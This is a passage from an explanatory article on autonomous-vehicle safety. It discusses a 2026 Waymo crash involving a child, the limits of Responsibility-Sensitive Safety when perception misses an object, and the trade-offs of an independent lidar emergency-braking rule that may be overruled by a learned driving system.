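Other RSS rules cover sideways distance, right of way and blocked views. The rule on blocked views is relevant to a crash in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) states that the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and that Waymo reported minor injuries. Head Topics reports that the car was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone.

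Suppose a child comes into view 1.5 m from the car's path and runs at 3 m/s. The child reaches the path *T* = 0.5 seconds later. A car that responds after *t* = 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time only if its speed is at most

*v = 2a(T − t) = 2 × 7 × 0.3 = 4.2 m/s*

or about 9 mph. At 17 mph, even a detector that recognised the child at once could not have prevented a collision in this example. The car would have had to slow down before there was anyone to detect. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's car was cautious enough for the time and place.

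Mobileye's researchers proved that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The proof assumes that the measured distances and speeds are correct. If the detector misses the vehicle ahead, the formula has no value for that vehicle's speed (*v_f*) and requires no gap. RSS can therefore prevent a learned driving system from following a detected vehicle too closely, but it can't detect a trailer that the perception software has missed.

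### Who has the last word

A safety layer that works independently of the learned detector could catch such misses. One candidate is a simple lidar rule that brakes for anything solid in the path, like the backup brake by Pan and colleagues. But the car then brakes whenever either system triggers. If the learned driver brakes for nothing once in 4,000 hours and the simple rule once in 28 hours, the car brakes for nothing about once in 28 hours. Passengers then get almost none of the added comfort of better perception, and the cars behind again have to react to the simple rule's needless braking.

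Supporters of such layers reply that the rule can have much narrower authority than an ordinary emergency brake. It can wait until the last moment, when the object is close and the measurements are most accurate. Braking that late often makes a crash less severe instead of preventing it. A car travelling at 80 km/h that starts braking at 7 m/s² one second before it would otherwise hit a stopped object still hits it at about 49 km/h.

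Another reply is to let the learned system overrule the simple one when it has good evidence that the obstacle is harmless, such as a cloud of steam. This removes much of the false braking, but the learned system again decides the cases where the two disagree. In the Phoenix alley, a simple lidar rule would probably have detected the pole, but a low damage score would have overridden the rule.

How much control the rule can have over braking depends largely on speed. At 10 km/h, a car can stop gently within about 1.3 m, so it can wait to apply the rule until an object is almost touching the bumper, and a false alarm does little harm. At motorway speed, the car has to apply the rule while the object is still far away. The same difficulty led Ford to make its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles.
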